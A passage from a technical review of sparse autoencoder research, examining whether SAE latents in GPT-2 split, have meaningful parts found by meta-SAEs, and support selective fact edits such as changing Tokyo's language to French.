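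This is much earlier than Dorrell's analysis suggests, since a change in strength doesn't move a point to a new ray. The encoder probably explains the difference. A latent fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a fixed threshold, so a latent that responds to a narrow arc for weak inputs will respond to a much wider arc for strong ones. Dividing the circle into narrow arcs then works badly, even though an ideal encoder could still use that division.

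Michaud and colleagues regard this result as the best argument that manifolds are not a serious problem in practice. They also looked for signs of the problem in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. If many latents covered one small manifold, their decoder directions should be very close together, but few latents had such close neighbours. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE where they examined these pairs, the neighbours were dead, so the pairs were not dividing anything between them.

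Later evidence is less reassuring. Shi and colleagues cite tests by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) on Llama 3.1 8B, in which five types of SAE kept using extra latents well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In shattering, almost separate sets of latents cover different parts of the manifold. In dilution, the sets overlap, but no small group of latents accounts for the whole manifold. In artificial data with known manifolds, SAEs captured them best when the number of active latents was close to the true level of sparsity, and did worse when it was higher or lower.

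Curvature may also affect where reconstruction error levels off. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports experiments on 150 artificial manifolds that varied in dimension and curvature. Dimension determined how quickly error fell as the dictionary widened, while curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width. The estimated error floors at six layers of a Gemma model followed the same pattern.

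### Does the number of features level off in practice?

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. To test whether SAEs have the same problem, the researchers used SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on a small network with 64 hidden neurons. The network was trained on three parity tasks, each of which required it to decide whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even.

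With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionaries widened. With a coefficient of 0.01, it was still growing at the largest width, and with a coefficient of 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a suitable penalty lets the SAE measure the network's own structure, while a weak one allows arbitrary subdivision. This fits Dorrell's limit, since splitting can stop at a larger error when the coefficient is larger.

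Their number of features isn't a tally of latents, however. They calculate each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation and then the exponential of the entropy:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten equally active latents count as ten, but rare latents add very little to $F$. If latents that together hold 10% of the activation each split in half, $F$ rises by only 7%, no matter how many latents split. In one SAE trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes, but $F$ was 5,600. The plateau shows that the commonly used latents had stopped splitting. Rare latents, which probably make up most of the extra latents in a wide dictionary, could still have been splitting.

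A stronger penalty also doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it usually lowers L0, which can make SAEs mix correlated features. *Sparse but Wrong* concluded that most commonly used SAEs already have an L0 below the right level. The number of latents in use could therefore stabilize while the latents represent mixtures of features. The coefficients from the parity experiment can't be carried over to the GPT-2 series, because a given coefficient's effective strength depends on the size of the activations and how the code scales the error.

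Earlier work on scaling measured error instead of counting features. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of how SAEs improve with size, which Leask and colleagues cite as the precedent for using layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues note that the OpenAI study's formula for error as a function of width needed a constant term, so the fitted error approaches a floor above zero. This floor doesn't show that the latents stop changing. In the colour and shape example, a dictionary can go from six latents to nine with no change in error, because the larger dictionary only lowers the penalty.

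### Is a split evidence about the model?

A latent can split because the model has finer features, because two of its features often occur together, because a feature is curved, or because the data is noisy. In each case, the wider dictionary contains more specific latents and has a lower loss, so a split is weak evidence that the model itself makes the finer distinction.

The text used for training also affects which latents are stable. In Dorrell's SAE, one latent responds to foreign words in English text and another to "as" and "like". On English web pages, the second almost always fires without the first. On French Wikipedia, the first is on so often that the second fires only alongside it, so a pair that was stable in English becomes an unstable hierarchy. GPT-2 and the SAE are the same in both cases. An SAE trained on the same model with French text would be expected to arrange these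 latents differently.

Some splits may reflect distinctions that the model uses, rather than being artefacts. For example, the base64 latents for letters and digits promoted different next tokens, which is some evidence that the model uses that distinction. There is no such evidence for the ten or more latents for name order in GPT-2 small. Researchers can test whether a split is an artefact by changing one latent at a time and checking whether the effects on the model's behaviour differ.

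A merged latent is also not always a mistake. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may combine features that usually occur together. If GPT-2 stored "blue square" as a single unit and never used its two parts separately, it would be correct to describe the model with a combined latent and incorrect to describe it with separate latents for colours and shapes.

The results are hardest to reconcile with the strong form of Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, that an arbitrarily large dictionary would return an ideal set of features. Dorrell's analysis shows that, for the idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, such a dictionary could contain one latent for each ray of data in the training set, which would make it more like an index of the text than a list of the model's features.

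## Can a latent be broken down into simpler parts?

The direction of a typical latent in GPT2-49152 is partly a sum of a few directions that it shares with other latents, many of which have a recognisable meaning. But on average, these shared directions account for only a little over half of the variation among the latents' directions. This is good evidence that latents are not atomic, but weaker evidence that the shared directions are the parts GPT-2 itself uses.

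### An SAE trained on another SAE

The evidence comes from meta-SAEs, introduced in the August 2024 forum post *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* by Bart, Michael and Patrick, who also co-wrote the later paper. A meta-SAE works like an ordinary SAE, except that it learns to reconstruct the decoder directions of an existing SAE instead of a language model's activations. This stage therefore needs no text, and GPT2-49152 provides 49,152 training examples, one for each latent, each a list of 768 numbers.

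The reconstruction of a decoder direction $d_i$ has the same form as in an ordinary SAE, with $g_k(d_i)$ for the activation of meta-latent $k$ and $m_k$ for its direction:

$$\hat{d}_i = b + \sum_k g_k(d_i)\, m_k$$

The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents, far too few to give each of the 49,152 latents its own. About four meta-latents are active on each latent, so the average meta-latent is active on about 85 latents, and training favours directions that many latents share. With 49,152 meta-latents, training would no longer favour shared directions, and Bart and colleagues expect that the meta-SAE would learn the original latents again.

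The meta-SAE controls sparsity with BatchTopK rather than an L1 penalty. The older TopK method keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so each input keeps $k$ on average. Suppose a batch has two inputs and $k$ is 2. The first input has activations of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second has 0.9 and 0.05. TopK keeps two from each, including the negligible 0.05. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, three from the first input and one from the second.

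After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison of activations across a batch, so the result for one input no longer depends on the others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Bussmann, Leask and Nanda tested the method on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, among other places. At the same average sparsity, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than TopK. The number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80.

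This flexibility suits a meta-SAE because some latents may be simple and others may have many parts. BatchTopK also lets researchers set the average number of parts directly, whereas with an L1 penalty they would have to try different coefficients until the average was about four. Because researchers choose the average, it isn't evidence of how many parts latents have. Bart and colleagues chose their settings after limited experimentation, partly because the results were interpretable, so some of the interpretability may be due to that choice.

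The post and the paper report different training lengths. Bart and colleagues used 2,000 batches of 16,384 directions, or about 667 passes through the data. Leask and colleagues report 2,000 passes with batches of 4,096, or three times as many passes and twelve times as many weight updates. These could be two separate runs, or one account could contain a mistake. The strengths in the next table come from the post and the overall scores come from the paper, so they may not describe the same meta-SAE.

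### What is "Einstein" made of?

Latent 11329 in GPT2-49152 fires on references to Albert Einstein. Six meta-latents are active on it:

| Meta-latent | Strength | Strength squared |
|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 0.096 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | 0.040 |
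| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| Total | | 0.369 |

The last column roughly estimates how much of the Einstein direction each part covers. It assumes that all the directions have length 1, the meta-latents are at right angles to one another and the bias is negligible. The total share covered would then be the sum of the squared strengths, which is 37%, and the sum of the six parts would have a cosine of 0.61 with the Einstein direction. This is below the 0.7 cut-off used for comparing GPT-2 dictionaries, so the sum would not count as a match for the latent it is supposed to reconstruct.

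The estimate is sensitive to small overlaps. If the six meta-latents had an average pairwise cosine of 0.1 and the best possible strengths for that set, they would cover about 55%.

The parts are sensible but generic. Bart and colleagues point out that the physics part covers electricity and energy rather than relativity and quantum mechanics, which appear less often in text. The part for words starting with E describes only the spelling of Einstein's name. Absorption could explain this last part, as with the "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B.

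Bart and colleagues expect such compound latents because a model processing a reference to Einstein probably also represents Germany and physics, and using one combined latent is sparser than using a separate one for each, as with "blue square".

They list other examples, which they call "slightly cherry-picked":

- A latent for rugby has parts for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and activities or processes in general.
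- A latent for the Android operating system has parts for mobile phones, operating systems and cities in California.
- A latent for democratic principles and social equality has parts for cultural identity and politics, regulation and policy, personal development, and phrases about emotions joined by conjunctions.

The California part is odd because a place is not a component of an operating system. The link may be the technology industry, since text about Android often mentions companies based there. The meta-latent would then reflect an association in the training text rather than part of what "Android" means. The parts of the democracy latent are even less closely related to it, and it would be hard to guess the latent from them.

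Two latents that Bart and colleagues describe as randomly selected give a better idea of ordinary cases. A latent for "parted", as in "parted ways", has parts for ending or stopping, phrases like "square off", words related to "portion" or "piece", crossings and boundaries, and collaborations. Most of these make sense, but "piece" belongs to a different meaning of "part". A latent for phrases like "sheet of" and "wall of" has three parts for different kinds of phrase with "of" or "with", one for physical descriptions, and one labelled "User prompts with 'to'", which has no clear connection to the latent. The post gives the same five strengths for the parts of both latents, from 0.35 to 0.18, so one set may be a copying error.

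Some meta-latents have no clear meaning. The most frequent one is active on 2% of latents, or about 980, more than ten times the average. Bart and colleagues suggest it might be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents don't explain.

### How much do the parts explain?

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions across the whole dictionary. At 100%, it would reconstruct every direction exactly, and at 0%, it would do no better than using the average direction for every latent.

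If the latents' directions were unrelated to one another, four meta-latents would probably cover far less than 55% of a typical direction. In 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would cover only about 5%, though training would raise this somewhat. The latents in GPT2-49152 must therefore share a great deal of structure.

A commenter on the post was not convinced that this counts against atomicity. The commenter argued that even an ideal SAE might allow a smaller, lossy meta-SAE if some properties were so rare that ignoring them added little error. One of the post's authors replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them for a meta-SAE to find.

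The estimate of 5% supports this reply, but only if atomic features have unrelated directions. They might not. A model could place "Monday" and "Tuesday" close together because they occur in similar contexts, without ever using their common component as a separate "weekday" feature. A meta-SAE would still find that component. Shi and colleagues make a related criticism, that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights without testing activations or interventions. (The forum post does include a small steering experiment.)

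The other 45% could have several sources:

- Some of it could be further meaningful parts. With an average of four active meta-latents, weaker parts don't make the cut.
- Parts that only a few latents share may not earn one of the 2,304 places in the dictionary.
- The encoder works in a single step and may choose the wrong meta-latents or the wrong strengths.
- A latent's direction may contain noise from its own training, especially if the latent rarely fires.
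- Some of it could be specific to the latent and have no simpler parts.

The last possibility matters most for atomicity. Bart and colleagues write that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents", and that the remainder may be unique to Einstein or may itself be decomposable. If the remainder is unique and indivisible, GPT-2 has an Einstein feature, and the latent combines it with several general ones. The latent is then still a compound, but a list of only its general parts, such as "scientist" and "German", would be incomplete.

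Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts the decomposition but says that Einstein may still be a good use of a dictionary entry. This is reasonable, since it would be hard to tell from six generic parts whether a model is processing a reference to Einstein.

### Can the explanations be trusted?

Leask and colleagues tested whether the parts identify the latent they came from. They used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, in three steps:

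1. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each SAE latent from examples of text that activated it to varying degrees.
2. For each meta-latent, it read the explanations and top examples of the latents on which that meta-latent was active, and described what they had in common.
3. For each latent in the test, it read the explanations of the active meta-latents and chose the best match from five latent explanations. One was correct and four belonged to random latents.

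GPT-4o-mini chose correctly for 73% of a random sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing, a gap too large to be due to chance. If the model guessed whenever the parts didn't help, it would need to recognise about two thirds of the latents to reach that score.

However, the test is fairly easy. Random latents from a dictionary of 49,152 are mostly about unrelated things, so "science" alone might be enough to pick out Einstein. A harder test would use alternatives like GPT2-49152's latent for Edison. The test is also somewhat circular because the latent being tested was among those used to explain its meta-latents in the second step. The effect should be small for a meta-latent that applies to 85 latents but could be large for one that applies to only a few.

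A more general worry is that an SAE can produce convincing explanations without learning much about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some of the SAEs' parameters at or near random values. In their mildest control, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They also trained some SAEs with the decoder completely frozen and others with the encoder completely frozen.

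Their main comparison gives these scores:

| Evaluation | Random control | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from an explanation whether text activates the latent | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The first row is the most relevant to meta-latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 passages that strongly activated it. A second copy then used the description to guess which of 100 passages activated the latent, half of which did. The control scored almost as well as the trained SAE, so a high score is weak evidence that training found the right directions.

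The controls are less random than they may sound, because a cosine of 0.8 with the starting point leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. A latent could therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma 2 2B. Stricter controls did worse. With the decoder completely frozen, variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, although concept detection still matched the trained SAE at one sparsity level. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on explanations.

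Shi and colleagues add that the encoder and thresholds can still be trained when the decoder is completely frozen. They also cite a test on GPT-2 small in which researchers edited a few latents to control which of two names the model predicted, and a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs.

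Their experiment on artificial data is relevant to the 55% figure. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the correct width and sparsity. When the features varied widely in frequency, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

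The meta-SAE also uses BatchTopK and explains less variance, so explaining 55% doesn't establish that the meta-latents are the true parts. The artificial problem was harder in one respect, because it had 32 features per dimension and the meta-SAE has only three entries per dimension. Its features were also independent of one another, unlike those in a language model.

Korznikov and colleagues didn't test GPT-2 or a meta-SAE. Repeating the multiple-choice test with meta-latents held near random directions would show how much of the 73% score depends on learning the right parts. A much lower score would considerably strengthen the case for the meta-latents, but a score close to 73% would undermine the test.

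### One part for "talk", several for its children

Meta-SAEs can also help explain what changes when a latent splits. To study this, Bart and colleagues trained another meta-SAE on the 195,840 decoder directions from all eight GPT-2 dictionaries together. They identified splits by looking for latents with cosine similarity above 0.7.

Latent 8326 in GPT2-24576 fires on the word "talk" and has only one active meta-latent, for talking or speaking. The post reports that it splits into seven latents in GPT2-49152 but lists six. All six keep the original meta-latent, and five add others:

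| Latent in GPT2-49152 | Meta-latents added to "talking/speaking" |
|---|---|
| "talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; conversation, discussion or interview |
| "talk" as the first word of a sentence | Verbs in the imperative |
| "talk" in the future ("let's talk about") | "let's" or "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "talk" | None |
| "talking" as an adjective ("talking point") | Verbs used as adjectives; profane or explicit language |
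| "talking" or "chatting" | Conversation, discussion or interview |

Apart from the profanity, the added parts match the narrower meanings well. They suggest that the narrower latents are less atomic than the one they came from. The latent for "talk" as a noun appears to be the old "talk" latent plus a grammatical property that applies to many other words. This fits Till's reading of the latent for "the" in mathematical writing.

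Bart and colleagues caution that the meta-SAE's training data may exaggerate the difference. A broad latent like "talk" can appear in several dictionaries with nearly the same direction. If it appears in five of them, its reconstruction error counts five times, so training strongly favors giving it its own meta-latent. The error for a narrow latent that exists only in the widest dictionaries counts once or twice, so that latent is more likely to be reconstructed from a combination of existing meta-latents.

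Bart and colleagues found that latents from narrower dictionaries activate fewer meta-latents on average. Recurring directions in the training data could produce this pattern even if broad and narrow latents were equally simple, so having one active meta-latent is not good evidence that "talk" is atomic. Keeping only one copy of each recurring direction would be a fairer test. The Einstein example does not have this problem because its meta-SAE used a single dictionary.

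### Can training make latents harder to break down?

How far latents decompose depends partly on how the SAE was trained. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs in which the first latents in the dictionary must reconstruct the activation by themselves. A general latent near the start therefore has to represent its feature even when a more specific later latent also covers it. Meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of these SAEs, compared with 55% for standard BatchTopK SAEs. If the shared parts came entirely from the language model, changing the training method should not make this much difference. But 42% is still far above chance, so most of the shared structure remains even when this kind of absorption is prevented.

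Levinson went further and trained a meta-SAE alongside the main one. Training alternated between the two, with ten steps for the main SAE and then five for the meta-SAE. The main SAE had to pay a penalty for each latent that the meta-SAE could reconstruct:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The penalty is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and falls as the error grows, at a rate set by $\sigma^2$. It pushes each decoder direction away from the combination of shared parts that currently comes closest to it.

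In GPT-2 large, the best penalty setting reduced the average strength of the correlation between two latents' firing by 7.5%. Explanation scores rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. Reconstruction error increased by 9.3%. A penalty about three times as strong made the correlations worse and raised the error by 13–20%. Levinson attributes this to the strong penalty forcing apart some directions that share structure because of real relationships in the data.

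The examples in this study differ from the Einstein latent, which stands for several properties that are all present at once. An ordinary SAE had one latent that fired for either meaning of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too", and the new method produced a separate latent for each. This split makes the latents more specific, but it doesn't show that training can separate "German" from "scientist" in a latent for someone who was both.

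## Are the parts more basic than the latents they came from?

Meta-latents are usually broader than the latents they come from, and swapping a few of them can change some of GPT-2's predictions about a city without changing others. But they closely resemble the latents of an ordinary narrow dictionary, and the published experiments don't show that GPT-2 uses them as building blocks.

### Would a narrow dictionary give the same parts?

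Bart and colleagues looked for the latents whose decoder directions are closest to that of the Einstein latent, both in its own dictionary and in GPT2-3072:

| Closest in GPT2-49152 | Cosine | Closest in GPT2-3072 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "physics" | 0.50 | Economics, maths or physics | 0.39 |
| Famous scientists and philosophers | 0.49 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| "astronomer" | 0.47 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
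| Edison | 0.47 | Germany and Germans | 0.31 |
| Famous writers and philosophers | 0.45 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| "scientist" | 0.43 | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

The GPT2-3072 list is much like the Einstein latent's list of meta-latents, which also includes science, prominent figures, German and astronomy. The GPT2-49152 list works less well as a decomposition, because Edison is similar to Einstein in many ways but being Edison is not a property of Einstein. The meta-latents can be somewhat broader than their counterparts in GPT2-3072. For example, the astronomy latent in GPT2-3072 fires mostly on the Moon, Earth, planets and asteroids, while the astronomy meta-latent also covers galaxies, black holes, astronauts and Star Wars.

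The resemblance extends beyond Einstein. Many meta-latents have no match above 0.7 in GPT2-49152 but do have one in GPT2-3072. Bart and colleagues also replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from the four narrowest dictionaries, then retrained the encoder. The meta-SAE performed only slightly worse than before. Leask and colleagues report a similar result and conclude that latents in wide dictionaries are composed of latents from narrower ones.

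This test is lenient, because the four dictionaries supply 11,520 candidate directions for 2,304 places. The result is still good evidence that the meta-SAE finds much the same level of description as a narrow SAE, not a deeper one. If so, meta-latents may share the faults of narrow dictionaries, whose latents can contain fragments of features that have no latent of their own.

Bart and colleagues also found a difference between the meta-latents and the latents in GPT2-3072. They first linked pairs of latents in GPT2-49152 that shared a meta-latent. They then made a second set of links between pairs that were close to the same latent in GPT2-3072, with a cut-off for closeness that gave the same number of links. Only 28.92% of the links appeared in both sets.

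This is far more than chance. If every meta-latent were active on 85 latents, the average number, the meta-latents would link less than 1% of all pairs, so two unrelated sets of links would overlap by about 1%. The true figure is somewhat higher because some meta-latents are much more active than others. The linking rules also differ, which could explain much of the disagreement. The meta-SAE gives each latent about four parts, while the cosine rule can link a latent through many overlapping neighbours or through none. A fairer comparison would use a sparse encoder for both sets of directions and measure how often two meta-SAEs trained from different random seeds agree.

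A commenter on the post gave another reason to expect differences. An ordinary SAE learns from tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in 100 affects its training 1,000 times as often as one that fires on one token in 100,000. A meta-SAE trains on both latents' directions equally often, so it should be coarser than an ordinary SAE for common concepts and finer for rare ones. One of the post's authors found this plausible and added that training also rewards meta-SAEs more for learning features that split a lot. The commenter suggested sampling each direction in proportion to its latent's average activation. That could produce a different list of parts, so what counts as a part of "Einstein" depends somewhat on how researchers weight the training examples.

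### Editing facts about Tokyo

If meta-latents are real parts, exchanging some of them should change some facts about a subject and leave others alone. Bart and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of RAVEL, a benchmark for this kind of selective change. They chose Paris, Tokyo and Cairo because each name and each answer the test needed is a single token in GPT-2.

GPT2-49152 has one latent for Tokyo and another for Paris. Bart and colleagues first swapped the whole latents, setting the Tokyo latent to zero and the Paris latent to the strength it has on text about Paris. They then edited the Tokyo latent's direction instead, rebuilding it from its meta-latents with some left out and some from the Paris latent added, and rescaling the result.

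The table gives the log-probability of Tokyo's answer and then of Paris's. A difference of 1 means one answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

| Fact | Unmodified | Whole latents swapped | Selected meta-latents exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country: Japan / France | −11.15 / −16.93 | −19.30 / −9.99 | −12.29 / −13.27 |
| Language: Japanese / French | −9.56 / −16.40 | −14.14 / −9.86 | −12.21 / −10.87 |
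| Continent: Asia / Europe | −12.41 / −14.85 | −14.61 / −13.31 | −13.14 / −14.38 |
| Currency: Yen / Euro | −11.20 / −14.97 | −13.24 / −12.35 | −13.27 / −11.50 |

Swapping whole latents changes all four answers. The meta-latent edit changes the language and the currency but not the country or the continent. Bart and colleagues acknowledge that some of these results are marginal. Japan was about 330 times as likely as France before the edit and only 2.7 times as likely after it.

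The edit is still more selective than that figure alone would show. It moved the gap between the two languages 74% as far as the full swap did and the gap between the two currencies 119% as far, but only 32% as far for country and continent. If the edit were just a weaker version of the full swap, with effects proportional to its strength, these percentages would all be the same.

But a weaker swap might be selective in another way. Under the same assumption of proportional effects, swapping the whole latents at half strength would change only the country, which no combination of meta-latents did. Bart and colleagues report only the full-strength swap, so the experiment doesn't show that whole latents must change every fact together.

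The probabilities are surprisingly low. Three of the four correct answers have starting log-probabilities below −10.8, the value for a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. Bart and colleagues used log-probabilities because GPT-2 small is poor at generating these facts. The test therefore compares continuations that the model is very unlikely to generate, so changing their order might not affect the text it produces.

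### Which edits worked?

The Tokyo latent has four meta-latents: city references, names starting with T, references to Japan, and endings of the form "-i*o". The Paris latent shares the one for city references and has four others: the letters "-us", French cities and regions, features of Romance languages such as accents, and capital cities. With four parts to remove and four to add, there are 256 possible edits. Bart and colleagues tried every combination and found these:

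| Facts that changed to Paris's | Removed from Tokyo | Added from Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | Nothing | All four |
| Language and currency | City references, T names, Japan | Romance languages |
| Country, language and currency | City references, T names, Japan | "-us" |
| All four | City references, T names, Japan | French cities and regions |

Some of these edits make sense. A meta-latent for Romance languages changes the language, and one for French places moves Tokyo to France and Europe. But a meta-latent for the letters "-us" also moves Tokyo to France. As a possible explanation, Bart and colleagues note that Paris is the only major capital ending in that sound, apart from Vilnius and Damascus. They find this unsatisfactory, especially since the edit also removes the meta-latent for city references.

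The rescaling may contribute. Suppose two meta-latents remain, at right angles to each other, each with a strength of 0.25. Restoring the direction to length 1 raises each to 0.71, so anything else the "-us" meta-latent carries could have almost three times its usual effect. That meta-latent's label may also be incomplete. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that a label based on the text that activates a latent may not describe what steering with that latent does. Latents they had labelled as AI self-disclaimers produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

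It is also odd that GPT-2 still places Tokyo in Japan after the edit that changes only language and currency. That edit removes the meta-latent for Japan and leaves only one original part, a spelling pattern. GPT-2 must be getting the country from somewhere else, perhaps from other latents or from tokens that earlier layers had already copied it to. The correct answer is therefore not evidence that the edit preserved a separate "country" part of the latent.

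Bart and colleagues describe the experiment as an informal case study. They used three hand-picked cities, one small model and one meta-SAE. They also selected the successful edits after seeing the results and didn't check for effects on other predictions. A useful control would be to run the same search over 256 combinations of random directions, since some of those might also change two facts out of four.

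### A larger test on 40 cities

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran a more systematic test of whole latents. They used 40 cities for which GPT-2 gives the correct country and continent when the prompt includes a few examples. For each pair of cities, they replaced the values of selected latents for one city with their values for the other. For example, replacing Toronto's "country" latents with Tokyo's should change the model's answer for Toronto's country from Canada to Japan, but its answer for the continent should remain North America.

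They trained a filter to choose the best latents for each fact, and scored the result by averaging the accuracy on the fact that should change and the fact that should stay the same. Leaving the model unchanged would score roughly 50%. At layer 5, the SAE from Bloom's February 2024 set scored 62–64%, an SAE from OpenAI 70%, and the model's own neurons 72–73%. A supervised method that learned directions for this task scored 94–96%.

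The supervised result suggests that GPT-2 stores country and continent in directions that researchers can separate, while SAE latents mix them. This supports the claim that latents are not atomic, and the experiment tests the model's behaviour as well as its weights. But the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities, so the supervised directions might not work for new ones. Some of the SAEs' deficit also came from poor reconstruction. When the reconstruction from Bloom's SAE replaced the real activation at layer 5, GPT-2 kept only 77–86% of its knowledge of the cities, even without edits.

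Chaudhary and Geiger didn't test meta-latents. They found that knowledge about a city starts to move away from the city's own token after layer 7, so an edit at layer 8, the layer used for the width series, may come too late for some facts. Any test of meta-latents would need a comparison with random directions, since Korznikov and colleagues' near-random SAEs did as well as trained SAEs at editing facts on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Shi and colleagues report that trained and control SAEs both scored near 0.5 at two other sites, so the benchmark did not distinguish them.

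### From "decomposable" to "not atomic"

The case against atomic latents has three steps:

1. A few shared, meaningful directions approximate many of the latents in GPT2-49152.
2. If a few shared directions approximate a latent, the feature it represents has simpler meaningful parts.
3. An atomic feature has no simpler meaningful parts, so many of these latents are not atomic.

The meta-SAE results support step 1, at least for a little over half of the variance, and step 3 follows from the definition. Most of the disagreement is about step 2.

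Step 2 can fail because indivisible features may still point in similar directions, as "Monday" and "Tuesday" might. Suppose a model has a group of 20 such features and the cosine between any two is 0.3. Their average direction then accounts for 34% of the squared length of each one. A meta-SAE could lower its error by giving that average a meta-latent, and a researcher would probably label it with the group's theme, even though by assumption none of the 20 features has parts.

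One of the post's authors replied that ideal latents would be unrelated to one another, but was unsure whether such latents are possible or desirable. This reply makes step 2 true by requiring "atomic" latents to be unrelated as well as indivisible. The conclusion is then well supported but narrower, because it only rules out latents that meet both conditions.

A second gap lies between decoder weights and the model's behaviour, because a direction can explain a lot of variance and have little effect on what the model does. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues that divided concept vectors in a language model into two components, the smaller of which typically contained 6–7% of the variance. Swapping the smaller component for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the larger component.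 The 55% of variance that the meta-SAE explains is therefore weak evidence of how much of the Einstein latent's effect on GPT-2 comes from its meta-latents.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives another warning: a dictionary entry can point in exactly the right direction yet never activate when the feature is present. In a toy experiment by Bal (2026), which Shi and colleagues also review, this happened for 2 of 22 closely matched features in a well-trained dictionary and for as many as 17 in a degraded one. A meta-SAE is even further from the model's activity because it never processes text.

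The result also depends on the meta-SAE's own width. A meta-SAE as wide as the SAE it decomposes would just copy that SAE. Nothing about GPT-2 determines how much narrower it should be, so its width has to be chosen, just as the original SAE's did.

Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs a quarter as wide as the SAEs they decomposed. The share of variance the meta-SAEs explained rose with SAE width for standard SAEs but stayed about constant for Matryoshka SAEs. If the rise came only from using wider meta-SAEs, both types should have shown it. The difference gives some support to the idea that latents in wider standard SAEs have more in common, though it doesn't show that the common directions are units of the model's computation.

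Bart and colleagues think meta-latents are plausibly "more atomic" than ordinary latents, but they don't claim to have found the true atoms. They would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. They also don't expect a series of meta-SAEs, each trained on the previous one, to keep finding more basic units, since meta-latents may themselves be common combinations of something else. One author expected other methods, such as writing wide latents as sparse sums of narrow ones, to support the same conclusion. Leask and colleagues likewise write that their methods do not identify canonical units.

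### Does "Einstein" contain "German"?

Bart and colleagues suggest that philosophy may help clarify what it means for one latent to be part of another. They refer to two views that Laurence and Margolis (1999) distinguish in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*.

On the containment model, a complex concept has other concepts as parts, so you cannot think it without also thinking them. "Dropped the accordion" contains "accordion", much as a sentence contains its words. On the inferential model, a concept gets its structure from its links to other concepts, which are usually dispositions to draw inferences. You can think of red without thinking of colour, as long as you are disposed to infer that red things are coloured.

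If the containment model applies, GPT-2 must represent "German" every time it represents Einstein, even in a passage about general relativity. Some latents could then be more basic than others, as parts are more basic than wholes. If the inferential model applies, GPT-2 can process Einstein's name without representing "German" and retrieve it only when the text turns to his nationality. "Einstein" would be linked to "physics", and "physics" might also be linked back to "Einstein". Bart and colleagues note that latents would then form a graph with cycles, not a hierarchy. They don't commit to either view.

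An SAE makes "German" look like a part of "Einstein" whether GPT-2 represents it that way or infers it. The Einstein latent has one fixed decoder direction, so it adds the same proportion of "German" every time it fires. If earlier layers of GPT-2 usually infer "German" from "Einstein", the L1 penalty pushes the SAE to put both into one latent, and the inferred feature then looks like a part of that latent. Measuring how strongly GPT-2 represents "German" on the word "Einstein" in different contexts would help distinguish containment from inference. A roughly constant level would fit containment, while a level that rises mainly when nationality matters would fit inference.

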